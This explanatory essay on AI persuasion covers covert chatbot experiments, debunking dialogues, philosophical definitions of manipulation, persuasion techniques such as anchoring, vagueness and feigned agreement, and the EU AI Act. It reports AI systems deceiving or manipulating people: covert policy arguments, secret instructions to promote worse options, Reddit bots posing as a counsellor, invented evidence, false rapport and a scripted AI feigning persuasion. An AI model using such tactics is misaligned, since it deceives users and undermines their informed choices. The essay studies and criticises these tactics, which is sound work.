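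If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of final answers would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or as high as 0.12, and even 0.12 would be only a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range.

The experiment shows that occasional, hidden arguments had far less influence than one focused conversation. It can't show why, because the two treatments differed in several ways at once. One possibility is that few people ever raised the policy. The table shows how large the covert effect would have to be among those who did, assuming that it had no effect on anyone else:

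| Share of users who raised the policy | Implied effect on each of them (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If a tenth of the users raised the policy, the covert arguments were about as powerful as the open conversation but reached only that tenth. If everyone raised it, the arguments were about a tenth as powerful as the open conversation. Some users of the ordinary chatbot must have raised the policy too, so researchers can use chat logs to compare them with people who raised it with the covert chatbot. This would show how the arguments affected those who encountered them. Researchers would have to classify people by the first time they raised the policy, since the covert chatbot's replies could affect whether they raised it again.

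Even people who encountered the arguments may not have paid much attention. Someone who wants help with a letter about taxes may skip a paragraph on tax policy, but in the open conversation the policy was the whole subject. People could also have encountered the hidden arguments weeks before giving their final answers.

Secrecy probably isn't the main reason for the weak effect. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. Hidden persuasion can also have a large effect when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about financial or emotional decisions. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and they raised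 the share of people who preferred such an option by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and 20 on emotional ones. However, few people have entrenched views about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy, one of the decisions in the experiment.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reasonable for a chatbot that waits for an opportunity to persuade, but the experiment didn't test one that keeps steering the conversation towards politics. One conversation changed views on the policy so much that they can't have been very entrenched, and a hidden campaign against firmer beliefs would presumably achieve even less.

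### The argument that real-world influence is small

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he cites estimates from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which separates receiving a message from accepting it. Including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs an estimated $48 to $75 with a chatbot, a useful but limited saving over the roughly $100 it costs with traditional campaign methods.

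Campaigns could try the technology in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies, and even if the chatbot changed one vote in every twenty conversations, the campaign would gain only 85 votes.

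Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about AI dialogue, because an advertisement can't answer objections and many other things affect an election. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is more relevant, but also incomplete. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached many real people. But the report could cover only operations that OpenAI had caught, and a more successful one might have been harder to spot.

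Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", partly because people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That reason doesn't fit the debunking studies, whose participants didn't know their beliefs would be challenged. In the first experiment of Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, participants began at an average of 81.8 on the 100-point scale. Tadepalli's point about attention is stronger, because those participants were paid to stay.

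Outside a study, people also hear from others who want them to distrust the chatbot. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) experiment on economic misconceptions, a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against participants' own party made it 28% less persuasive and led them to argue back more. Someone who hears such warnings every week from politicians they trust might be even harder to persuade.

The best reply to the sceptics is that people increasingly come to chatbots with their own questions. A voter who asks about a candidate is already paying attention, so nobody has to persuade them to answer an unwanted text. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes campaigns learning to influence the answers. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what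 chatbots say about them.

It is less clear that ordinary answers change political views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for one side with models that discussed an issue in their usual way. The models told to argue clearly changed people's views. The others had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A model's ordinary slant may therefore not sway people who bring their own questions, but a company or campaign could still sway them by telling the model to persuade them.

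One unusual field case suggests that AI can change minds where people invite disagreement. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, discusses an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where members invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, although some lied about who they were, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch still judges that AI is less influential in the world than the laboratory results suggest.

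Both sides have little evidence. The sceptics rely on one long field experiment with a passive chatbot and a low reply rate in one campaign. Their critics can show that many people consult chatbots, but not that the answers change firmly held views.

### Field tests that would help decide

Researchers could start with the gap between the covert chatbot and the open conversation. They would tell half the users that their chatbot might argue for a policy and leave the other half unaware. Within each half, the chatbot would either wait for the subject to come up or raise it once a week. Comparing the four groups would show how much secrecy and exposure each contribute to the gap. They would also need to record how often people read or answered the arguments, and explain the experiment to all the users afterwards.

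Testing a debunking chatbot on the public is harder because few people respond. If 1.7% of believers accepted an invitation and the dialogue lowered their belief by 12 points, average belief among everyone invited would fall by only 0.2 points. Under the assumptions used earlier for backfire, detecting that drop would take about 150,000 people in each group.

A better plan would be to invite everyone to chat with an AI and assign topics at random only after people reply. Half of those who reply would discuss their theory and half something unrelated. The reply rate would measure the chatbot's reach, and the difference between the two halves would measure its effect on people willing to talk. Detecting a lasting change of 3 points would take about 1,400 people who both reply and answer the follow-up. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the researchers would need to invite at least 82,000 people.

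Researchers should invite people with entrenched views, such as members of groups that promote a theory, without offering payment. They should measure participants' beliefs again after six months or a year, when participants will have had time to hear the false claim repeated. They should also record relevant behaviour, such as whether someone who distrusts vaccines gets vaccinated, because people may rate a belief lower without changing what they do.

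## What makes an attempt to change a mind manipulative?

A field test could show that a debunking chatbot reaches committed believers and lowers their confidence for a year, but not whether it treats them fairly. According to Simon, a manipulator deceives people instead of giving them reasons to weigh. This fits a chatbot that invents a cameraman's confession. It fits less well with nagging or a guilt trip, which needn't involve deception, or with a chatbot that tells only the truth but chooses its facts carefully. Philosophers have proposed more exact definitions, which lead to different verdicts on the same conversation.

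### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which changes a person's decision in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They imagine a manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that they will earn more commission, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who refuses. Even the threat, which leaves the staff only one acceptable choice, isn't manipulation by this definition, because they know what she is doing and why they gave in.

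Susser and colleagues illustrate what counts as manipulation with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends parade fine martinis in front of him until he gives in. This isn't manipulation, because they tempt him openly. In the other, different friends hear that he plans to spend the evening drinking, and they share articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he will see them. He reads the articles and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though he made a better decision by his own standards, because he doesn't know that his friends arranged it.

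The clearest AI example is the chatbot that secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks. It had almost no effect, and Susser and colleagues think an attempt has to succeed to count as manipulation. But they call a strategy a "manipulative practice" if a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate people, and the chatbot fits that description whatever its results.

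Debunking dialogues are harder to classify. Participants could soon see that the AI disagreed with them, but the standard instructions hadn't mentioned that it would try to change their minds. The researchers were in a similar position to the friends who shared the articles, but could easily fix this by telling participants the aim.

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is often perfectly visible. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill about Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she can see exactly what he is doing.

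Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees the pressure in such cases either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it but gives in for a bad reason. Klenk thinks this makes too much depend on the victim. If hidden influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it, governments might teach people to be more alert instead of restraining the manipulators. The idea of a manipulative practice partly answers this objection, because a strategy can be wrong even when someone sees through it, but it doesn't help with the case of Janice's father, who hid nothing.

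### Influence that goes around reason

Other writers define manipulation by what it does to a person's thinking. According to Susser and colleagues, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine. Someone who bought a drink because of a message they never consciously noticed would have had no chance to examine or reject that message.

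An influence can work without deliberation and still not be clearly manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists graphic pictures of diseased lungs among influences that aren't obviously manipulative, though they work through fear and may tell smokers nothing new. Klenk points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that people also accept much of what trustworthy sources tell them without deliberating. Few people would say that a reliable doctor manipulates patients who take her word.

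The definition also doesn't fit lies well. The chatbot that invented a NASA memo and a cameraman's confession engaged its listener's reason, but with false evidence. For AI systems that argue with evidence, false evidence is a more realistic danger than subliminal messages.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons and interfere with it so that it leads them wrong. Applying this account requires knowing which reasons a person really has, which is fairly easy when the question is whether astronauts landed on the moon and much harder when it is how to vote.

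### Falling short of the influencer's own standards

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. In his view, a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of these standards, as the manipulator understands them. Iago does this in Shakespeare's *Othello* when he gives Othello false beliefs and suspicions that Iago knows are baseless.

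This explains what lies, exaggerated fears and undeserved guilt have in common. It also separates lies from honest mistakes. A campaigner who passes on a wrong crime figure in good faith has misinformed people but hasn't manipulated them.

Janice's father, in Barnhill's story, is also a problem for Noggle. He thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so he isn't trying to produce an emotion he considers inappropriate, and on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her. A sincere fanatic who frightens recruits wouldn't count as a manipulator either. Some philosophers instead judge the belief or emotion by objective standards, but then an honest teacher who passes on an error starts to look like a manipulator.

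Nagging is a difficult case for a different reason. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgement.

Applying the 1996 account to a chatbot raises the question of whose standards matter. The company that built the chatbot may not know what it will say in a particular conversation, and people disagree about whether the chatbot itself has standards or intentions.

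### Indifference to good reasons

Klenk's own account focuses on what the manipulator doesn't care about. His 2021 definition has two parts:

1. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Janice's father meets both conditions if he chose guilt because it would work. A politician in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), an example taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, also meets them. She gives voters rational arguments only because she knows they win elections, and she would use scare stories if those worked better.

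Klenk applies this to machines by looking at the function of a message instead of anyone's intentions. Suppose a website automatically tests different designs on visitors and keeps whichever produces the most sales. The winning design might make it very hard to cancel a subscription. Nobody planned to trap customers, and the software may have no intentions, but visitors see that design because it sells, regardless of whether it helps them understand their reasons for buying. An investigator can therefore ask why a system produced a particular message without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

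The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other proposals, including that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that a designer is responsible for failing to take enough care. Klenk's approach has a practical advantage, because developers can examine how they trained a chatbot and how it selects its replies.

In the British persuasion study, a second model picked whichever of the chatbot's draft replies it predicted would be most persuasive. On Klenk's account, that selection is manipulative even when the chosen reply is a sound argument. A developer could instead reject drafts that contain false claims or leave out important evidence, and choose the clearest of the rest. This might barely reduce a debunking chatbot's effectiveness, since telling the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them lowered conspiracy beliefs about as much as the original instructions did.

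The main objection to Klenk's definition is that indifference is everywhere. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative, as is much of what parents do to get young children to cooperate. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but it means that calling a chatbot manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should object to it. His definition also covers what manipulators do but not what it is to be manipulated. Gorin's politician may have a bad attitude towards her voters, but they still heard good arguments. Klenk says that philosophers need to work out in more detail what it takes to reveal reasons to someone.

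### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, offer practical definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Neither definition mentions the AI's intent.

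They then separate process harm, which comes from how an AI persuades someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person believes or does as a result. Either can occur without the other. The two bad results in this table are based on their examples, and the two good results are invented.

| Method | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | A woman hears why the moon photographs show no stars and gives up a false belief | A parent hears sound reasons to serve a nutritious meal, unaware that the child is allergic to an ingredient |
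| Manipulation | A man gets a useful vaccine because a chatbot invented a neighbour's death | A chatbot convinces a man that he has no friends, and he harms himself |

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the process of persuasion, partly because its results depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight. A developer can't foresee every case, but can check whether a chatbot misrepresents evidence or plays on fear. Manipulated people are also more likely to make choices that are bad for them, so a fairer process should prevent some bad results.

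El-Sayed and colleagues also say that there is widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation. But philosophers disagree about which methods count as manipulative, and Shlomo Cohen, who defines manipulation broadly, argues that it isn't even typically bad. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition also shares a difficulty with accounts based on reason, because people sensibly use mental shortcuts all the time. And they acknowledge that real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites medical research and then shames a client about their body. Examining the parts of such a conversation is more useful than giving a single verdict on the whole.

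Good results are a weak defence for a manipulative debunking chatbot, because an honest method seems to work, and better than appeals to feeling. Most philosophers do think an interrogator may trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But on a common view, the trick is still wrong to some extent. The lives it saves outweigh that wrong, but the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work.

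### Three simple rules that fail

Requiring a chatbot to make only true claims would not be enough to prevent manipulation. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that 10% of patients die. These describe the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. A surgeon could therefore pick the wording to get agreement without saying anything false. Selecting facts can do much more damage, as in the earlier example, where the listener heard the two strange facts about the moon landings and none of the eight ordinary ones.

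Another rule is that persuasion is acceptable if the person knows about it. Gorin describes an employee who wants a promotion and encourages a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. The rival knows exactly what the employee is doing, but relapses anyway and loses the promotion. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, but it is clearly unacceptable.

Warnings are even less useful against lies. If a chatbot announced that it would try to persuade people and that some of its claims would be false, users would still have to work out which ones, and participants in the British experiments could barely tell how much of what they read was inaccurate. Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not make them wary either. Wardle and colleagues suggest that some users imagine a chatbot consulting comprehensive databases, and that people who trust it without understanding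 how it produces its claims may defer to it instead of evaluating those claims.

The third rule, that persuasion is fine if the person is glad afterwards, is unreliable because the persuasion itself may have produced the gladness. People who were unsure about a conspiracy theory rated an AI that misled them more favourably than one that argued against the theory. Anger is also a poor guide, since some participants in the debunking experiments were furious with a chatbot that was giving them evidence.

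A stricter version would ask whether the person is still glad after learning exactly how the persuader did it. This would catch many secret methods, but it would still miss some manipulation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman is tempted to return to an abusive partner she has decided to leave, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She might be grateful even after finding out, and the friend may have been right to do it, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better.

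A chatbot could satisfy all three rules and still mislead someone. It might say upfront that it will argue NASA staged the moon landings, present only the two strange but true facts, and leave the listener pleased to have learned something. A lawyer in court is allowed to argue this selectively because another lawyer will answer. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the user hears the other side only if they look for it or the designers build it in.

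### Who has the authority to correct someone?

Even when a method is perfectly fair, people still disagree about when anyone is entitled to treat another person's belief as an error. Supporters of correction point out that false beliefs do harm, as when someone refuses a vaccine because of one. They also argue that false beliefs make people less free. A mother who wants to protect her child but wrongly thinks a medicine is poisonous can reason carefully and still fail to protect the child. On this view, telling her the truth helps her do what she already wants.

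Freiling and colleagues objected in 2023 that calling disagreement misinformation gives experts licence to treat people as patients. Someone who sees a belief as a symptom will look for the fastest way to weaken it and may stop asking whether it could be true, which is close to what Klenk means by indifference. Renzo argues that manipulating people, even for their own benefit, fails to treat them as free to choose their own ends and how to pursue them.

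This objection is weakest for settled facts. A person who thinks the moon landings were staged usually wants to believe what is true, and so does the person correcting them. Both can look at photographs and tracking records that neither controls, and in principle that evidence could show that the corrector is wrong.

None of this holds for a dispute about values, such as how severely to punish crime. A chatbot that sets out to "correct" a man's wish for longer prison sentences would replace his priorities with those of whoever wrote its instructions. It could offer him arguments for shorter sentences, but should present them as ones he may reasonably reject.

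Disagreements over contested policies usually mix facts and values. People who disagree about a higher minimum wage may disagree about how many jobs would be lost and how many losses would be acceptable. A chatbot can correct a misquoted study, but calling one side's whole position misinformation would settle the question with a label. Mistakes about who is right also matter more in politics than in shopping. Susser and colleagues argue that people's ability to make up their own minds is more fundamental in politics, so the same kind of interference calls for a stronger response.

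Correctors can be wrong about facts too, so a chatbot needs to be able to concede. If real conspiracies were as common among a million users' theories as in the 2024 debunking study, a chatbot that always argued against the user would try to talk 12,000 people out of something true.

The objection doesn't show that people should leave false beliefs alone. Others will go on promoting those beliefs, so a believer will face persuasion even if no one corrects them. Refusing to tell an adult that they are wrong can also be condescending. A person who gives reasons, listens to the answer and is willing to change their own mind treats the believer as an equal. The comparison to a patient applies mainly to correctors who have already ruled out changing their own minds.

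### Questions to ask about any dialogue

Philosophers don't have to agree on a definition before anyone can judge a chatbot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill argues that in many practical cases it matters more to find the specific feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. The competing accounts suggest five questions:

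- Are the claims true? Someone independent should check a sample of conversations, including any sources the AI names.
- Would the person reach the same conclusion after hearing what the AI left out? A well-informed opponent could read the conversation and list the missing facts.
- Does the person know what the AI is trying to achieve, and for whom? Susser and colleagues imagine smokers discovering that the alcohol industry had paid for the health warnings on cigarette packets in order to push them towards drink. Everyone could see the warnings, but not their purpose.
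- Can the person check the claims, argue back and keep their view? At five minutes per claim, checking a conversation with 13 factual claims takes more than an hour, and checking one with 37 takes about three hours. Fewer claims with better sources would give people a more realistic chance to reject them.
- Did the person agree to this kind of conversation, and can they end it? Someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop isn't necessarily manipulating anyone, but is still going too far.

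The debunking experiments do better on truth than on consent, because participants agreed to join a study but not to have their beliefs challenged. Researchers can justify some secrecy if they explain the study afterwards. A company or government that offers a debunking chatbot to the public has no experiment to protect, so it can tell people what the chatbot is for before they start.

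## Techniques that shift what a person finds acceptable

A campaigner who wants Ana to accept a $25 minimum wage can give her evidence about jobs and prices, or can mention $40 first so that $25 sounds moderate. Mentioning $40 gives her no new information about wages, but it may change which figures she considers reasonable. Techniques like this are much older than chatbots, and most have both honest and dishonest uses. AI researchers have rarely tested them one at a time, so much of the evidence comes from older experiments between people.

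### Common ground and small steps

Starting from common ground means opening with something the person already accepts. A chatbot talking to someone who distrusts vaccines might begin by agreeing that drug companies have sometimes hidden safety problems. That statement falls within the person's latitude of acceptance, so the chatbot may seem less like an opponent when it moves on to claims the person is less willing to accept.

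The evidence for exchanging stories without passing judgment is stronger for people than for AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites field experiments in which human canvassers durably shifted entrenched attitudes this way. In the British and conspiracy experiments, chatbots gained little from that approach or from building rapport. Appealing to common ground is fair if the shared point is true and relevant. The history of drug companies qualifies, but a chatbot's claim to support the person's football team would be false and irrelevant.

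Moving in small steps keeps each message close to the edge of what the person accepts. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported an experiment in which a researcher asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed. In another group, which a different researcher had asked two weeks earlier to put up a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed to the large one. The experiment measured whether people complied with a request, so it doesn't show that a series of small arguments would change a belief.

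A stepwise argument is fair when each step gives a reason for the next. Someone who accepts that independent observers tracked the Apollo flights has some reason to think that the spacecraft reached the moon. But suppose a chatbot asks Ana whether $18 is so different from $17, then whether $19 is so different from $18, and so on up to $25. Each difference is too small to be worth arguing about, but the chatbot has given her no reason to want $25.

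It also matters whether she knows what the chatbot is arguing for. If it hides its conclusion, she may see it only after agreeing to several earlier points, and then she has to take something back to object. A developer can test a stepwise argument by stating the conclusion at the start and checking whether the argument still works. Evidence about jobs still would, but the one-dollar steps probably wouldn't.

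### Making a position look closer

Vague wording lets people assume that a speaker agrees with them, an effect called assimilation. Two voters can applaud "sensible limits on immigration" even if one wants to halve it and the other wants to leave it almost unchanged. In survey experiments published in 2009, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found that vague positions did not generally reduce support for candidates. Voters made hopeful guesses about what vague candidates from their own party believed.

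Vagueness is honest when the speaker hasn't decided or the evidence supports only a range, but it misleads when the speaker has a definite position and relies on the listener to misread it. A chatbot could get a vaccine sceptic to agree that people should "use vaccines responsibly", which the sceptic takes to mean hardly ever. A researcher might count this as persuasion even though the sceptic's view hasn't changed. Asking which vaccines the sceptic would accept for their own child would expose the mistake.

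Presenting an extreme option can make a moderate one seem less extreme by contrast, as it did for the students who read a proposal for a 50% rise in tuition fees before judging a 15% rise. Robert Cialdini and colleagues found a similar pattern with requests in 1975. When they asked students to accompany young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, 17% agreed. Half agreed if they had first refused to volunteer as a counsellor for two hours a week for two years. But when the experimenters only described the larger commitment before asking about the zoo, 25% agreed. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from people's wish to return the experimenters' concession, and less from contrast.

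If surgery is a realistic choice, a doctor who describes it before recommending physiotherapy is informing the patient. If the doctor mentions it only to make months of exercises sound easy, the patient gets a false idea of the alternatives. This is harder to spot with a chatbot because users often ask it to list the options. A user who sees $15, $25 and $40 may assume that $25 is the middle of the real debate. If the chatbot also said who supports each figure, the user could check whether that is true.

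### Shared values, false agreement and too many claims

An appeal to someone's own values presents a position they reject as following from something they accept. A chatbot might tell a man who values self-reliance that a vaccinated family depends less on hospitals. In the AI experiments on election fraud and British politics, such appeals added little or nothing.

Persuaders don't have to share the value they appeal to. A secular doctor can tell a religious patient that the leaders of the patient's church support vaccination, as long as this is true and the doctor doesn't pose as a believer. Some people would still find it insincere to offer a reason the doctor doesn't hold, but the patient does hold it and can judge whether the conclusion follows.

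Feigned agreement makes the speaker seem closer to the listener's position, whatever the message says. In an experiment by Eder and colleagues, participants trusted a chatbot more when it took their side. A chatbot that pretended to agree and then changed sides might benefit from that trust, but the experiment didn't test this. If a chatbot says "I used to doubt the moon landings too", the claim is false because the chatbot has no such past. Conceding the points on which the person is right has a similar effect without deception.

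Another way to shift what a person finds acceptable is to give them so much information that a position becomes tiring to reject. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who tried to check an AI's business recommendations. The AI responded with large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for, which could push them to override their own judgment. Giving people more facts is also what makes chatbots persuasive, so it is hard to distinguish a thorough answer from one that overwhelms the reader.

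If 30% of a chatbot's claims are false and a listener checks three at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But no number of checks will reveal what the chatbot left out. A fair chatbot would put its few strongest points first, include the best evidence against them, and give more detail when asked.

### A second AI that pretends to be persuaded

People often take another person's change of mind as a sign that an argument is good. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested whether an AI could exploit this. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had an AI encourage them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as another listener and at first expressed scepticism. In two of these groups, its instructions changed in the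 third round and it said it was convinced, while in the other it kept expressing doubt.

The researchers measured attitudes on a five-point scale. These are the average gains compared with the group in which Yuu went on doubting, after a friendly chat with the participant beforehand:

| Group | Extra attitude change (points) |
|---|---|
| Friendly chat with Yuu, who was then persuaded | 0.63 |
| No second AI | 0.36 |
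| No friendly chat, Yuu persuaded | 0.20 |

When the friendly chat came first, a second AI that pretended to be won over made the persuasion clearly more effective than one that kept doubting. Pretending to be won over was not clearly more effective than having no second AI, and without the chat it may have been slightly less effective. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a visible doubter weakens persuasion than that a fake convert strengthens it.

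Participants' own acceptance seemed to rise sharply in the round when Yuu gave in. However, they rated their acceptance afterwards, while rereading the conversation, and they had practised spotting when Yuu accepted an argument. The attitude questions also changed, from how people ate to how they would like to eat. Few people have entrenched views against balanced meals, so the effect on someone with entrenched views is unknown.

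A conversation partner who is scripted to be persuaded could widen someone's latitude of acceptance by suggesting that people like them accept the position being argued for. Sasaki and Inaba's AI agent Yuu followed such a script, so its change of mind was worthless as evidence, because a bad argument would have convinced it too. Telling users that Yuu is an AI would not fix this unless they also knew about the script. Sasaki and Inaba chose the name "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'" partly so that participants wouldn't think it was there to be persuaded. A second AI would be legitimate if its job were to raise the best objections and it conceded only when the first AI answered them.

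Developers may not know which of these techniques their chatbots use. Wardle and colleagues point out that researchers typically give a persuasive chatbot only a paragraph or so of instructions, and the model makes the remaining choices during the conversation. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether the chatbot flattered people or pretended to agree with them.

### The same vaccine correction in three versions

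Leila has a one-year-old son and thinks it 70% likely that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism. There is good evidence that it doesn't. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children in Denmark and reported in 2019 that those who had the vaccine were no more likely to develop autism. The vaccine does have side effects. About one dose in 3,000 to 4,000 causes a febrile seizure, a convulsion brought on by fever. These seizures are frightening but rarely do lasting harm.

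Suppose that her local health service offers a chatbot, which always tells her that it is an AI.

An open and accurate chatbot tells her that it will explain why researchers think the vaccine doesn't cause autism, and that she can stop whenever she likes. It asks what worries her, describes the Danish study and links to it. It says that even a study this large could miss an extremely rare effect. It tells her about fever and seizures before asking whether she wants to book an appointment.

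This version meets the standards of truth, openness and consent. People could still disagree about whether a health service should start such conversations with parents who haven't asked for them, and about the wording, since "one in 3,000 has a seizure" sounds worse than "99.97% don't".

In a stepwise conversation with an undisclosed goal, the chatbot invites Leila to talk about keeping toddlers healthy. It asks whether she would like to protect her son from measles, and then whether comparing large groups of children is a good way to find out what causes a condition. Once she agrees to both, it presents the Danish study, the seizure risk and the booking page.

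She gets the same facts as before, and the question about comparing groups helps her understand why the study matters. But she agreed to a different conversation. Susser and colleagues describe manipulation as hidden influence, which makes the early questions suspect because she doesn't know their purpose. Klenk would ask whether the developer chose this order to make the evidence clearer or because it produced more bookings. A defender could reply that any parent who discusses toddlers with a health service should expect vaccines to come up. Stating the aim at the start would resolve the dispute, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that it would not make the conversation much less persuasive.

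A chatbot can combine false rapport with one-sided evidence. It tells a woman who has doubts about the measles vaccine, "I had exactly the same doubts when I first looked into this." It then makes 25 true claims about the dangers of measles and the vaccine's safety record, but never mentions the vaccine's risk of seizures.

The chatbot had no doubts, so it was dishonest to say it did. "Many parents worry about this" would have been just as kind, and true. The omitted side effect is harder to judge. Seizures have nothing to do with autism, so knowing about the risk shouldn't change what Leila believes about autism, but it is relevant to whether she vaccinates. If 100,000 parents had their children vaccinated after this conversation, about 25 to 33 of the children would have a seizure, and their parents might reasonably wonder what else the chatbot had left out besides that risk.

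A fully informed parent would probably still choose the vaccine, since measles is far more dangerous. Some doctors might defend the omission for that reason, but it is also a good reason to trust Leila with the information. The omission would be easier to excuse if she had asked only about autism and the chatbot hadn't offered an appointment.

### What European law prohibits

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, would probably not ban any of these versions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits some manipulative AI, but the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, explain that all four of these conditions must hold:

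1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

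A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so large.

The test of material distortion covers more than lying. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the available options and their risks and benefits, so leaving out the seizure risk could count against the health service. It also suggests that authorities draw on consumer law, under which the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group. When manipulation is highly personalised, they may look at specific individuals instead, which would suit conversations that differ for every user.

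The distortion does not have to be intentional. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that learns manipulative techniques because they raised its scores in training. Developers get some leeway for a chatbot's accidental errors if they warn users and take precautions, but less in areas such as health, education and elections.

The ban requires significant harm, and the one-sided chatbot's deception probably doesn't lead to any, because vaccination protects Leila's son. The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. If an anti-vaccine group used the same false rapport and one-sided facts to talk parents out of vaccinating, and children caught measles, the ban could well apply.

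The Commission accepts this consequence of the law. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Article 5 doesn't prohibit this because the temporary discomfort is much smaller than the long-term benefit to their health. The chatbot still doesn't meet the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to evaluate the information. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them will find the law too weak. Others may think fines this large are justified only when someone is harmed.

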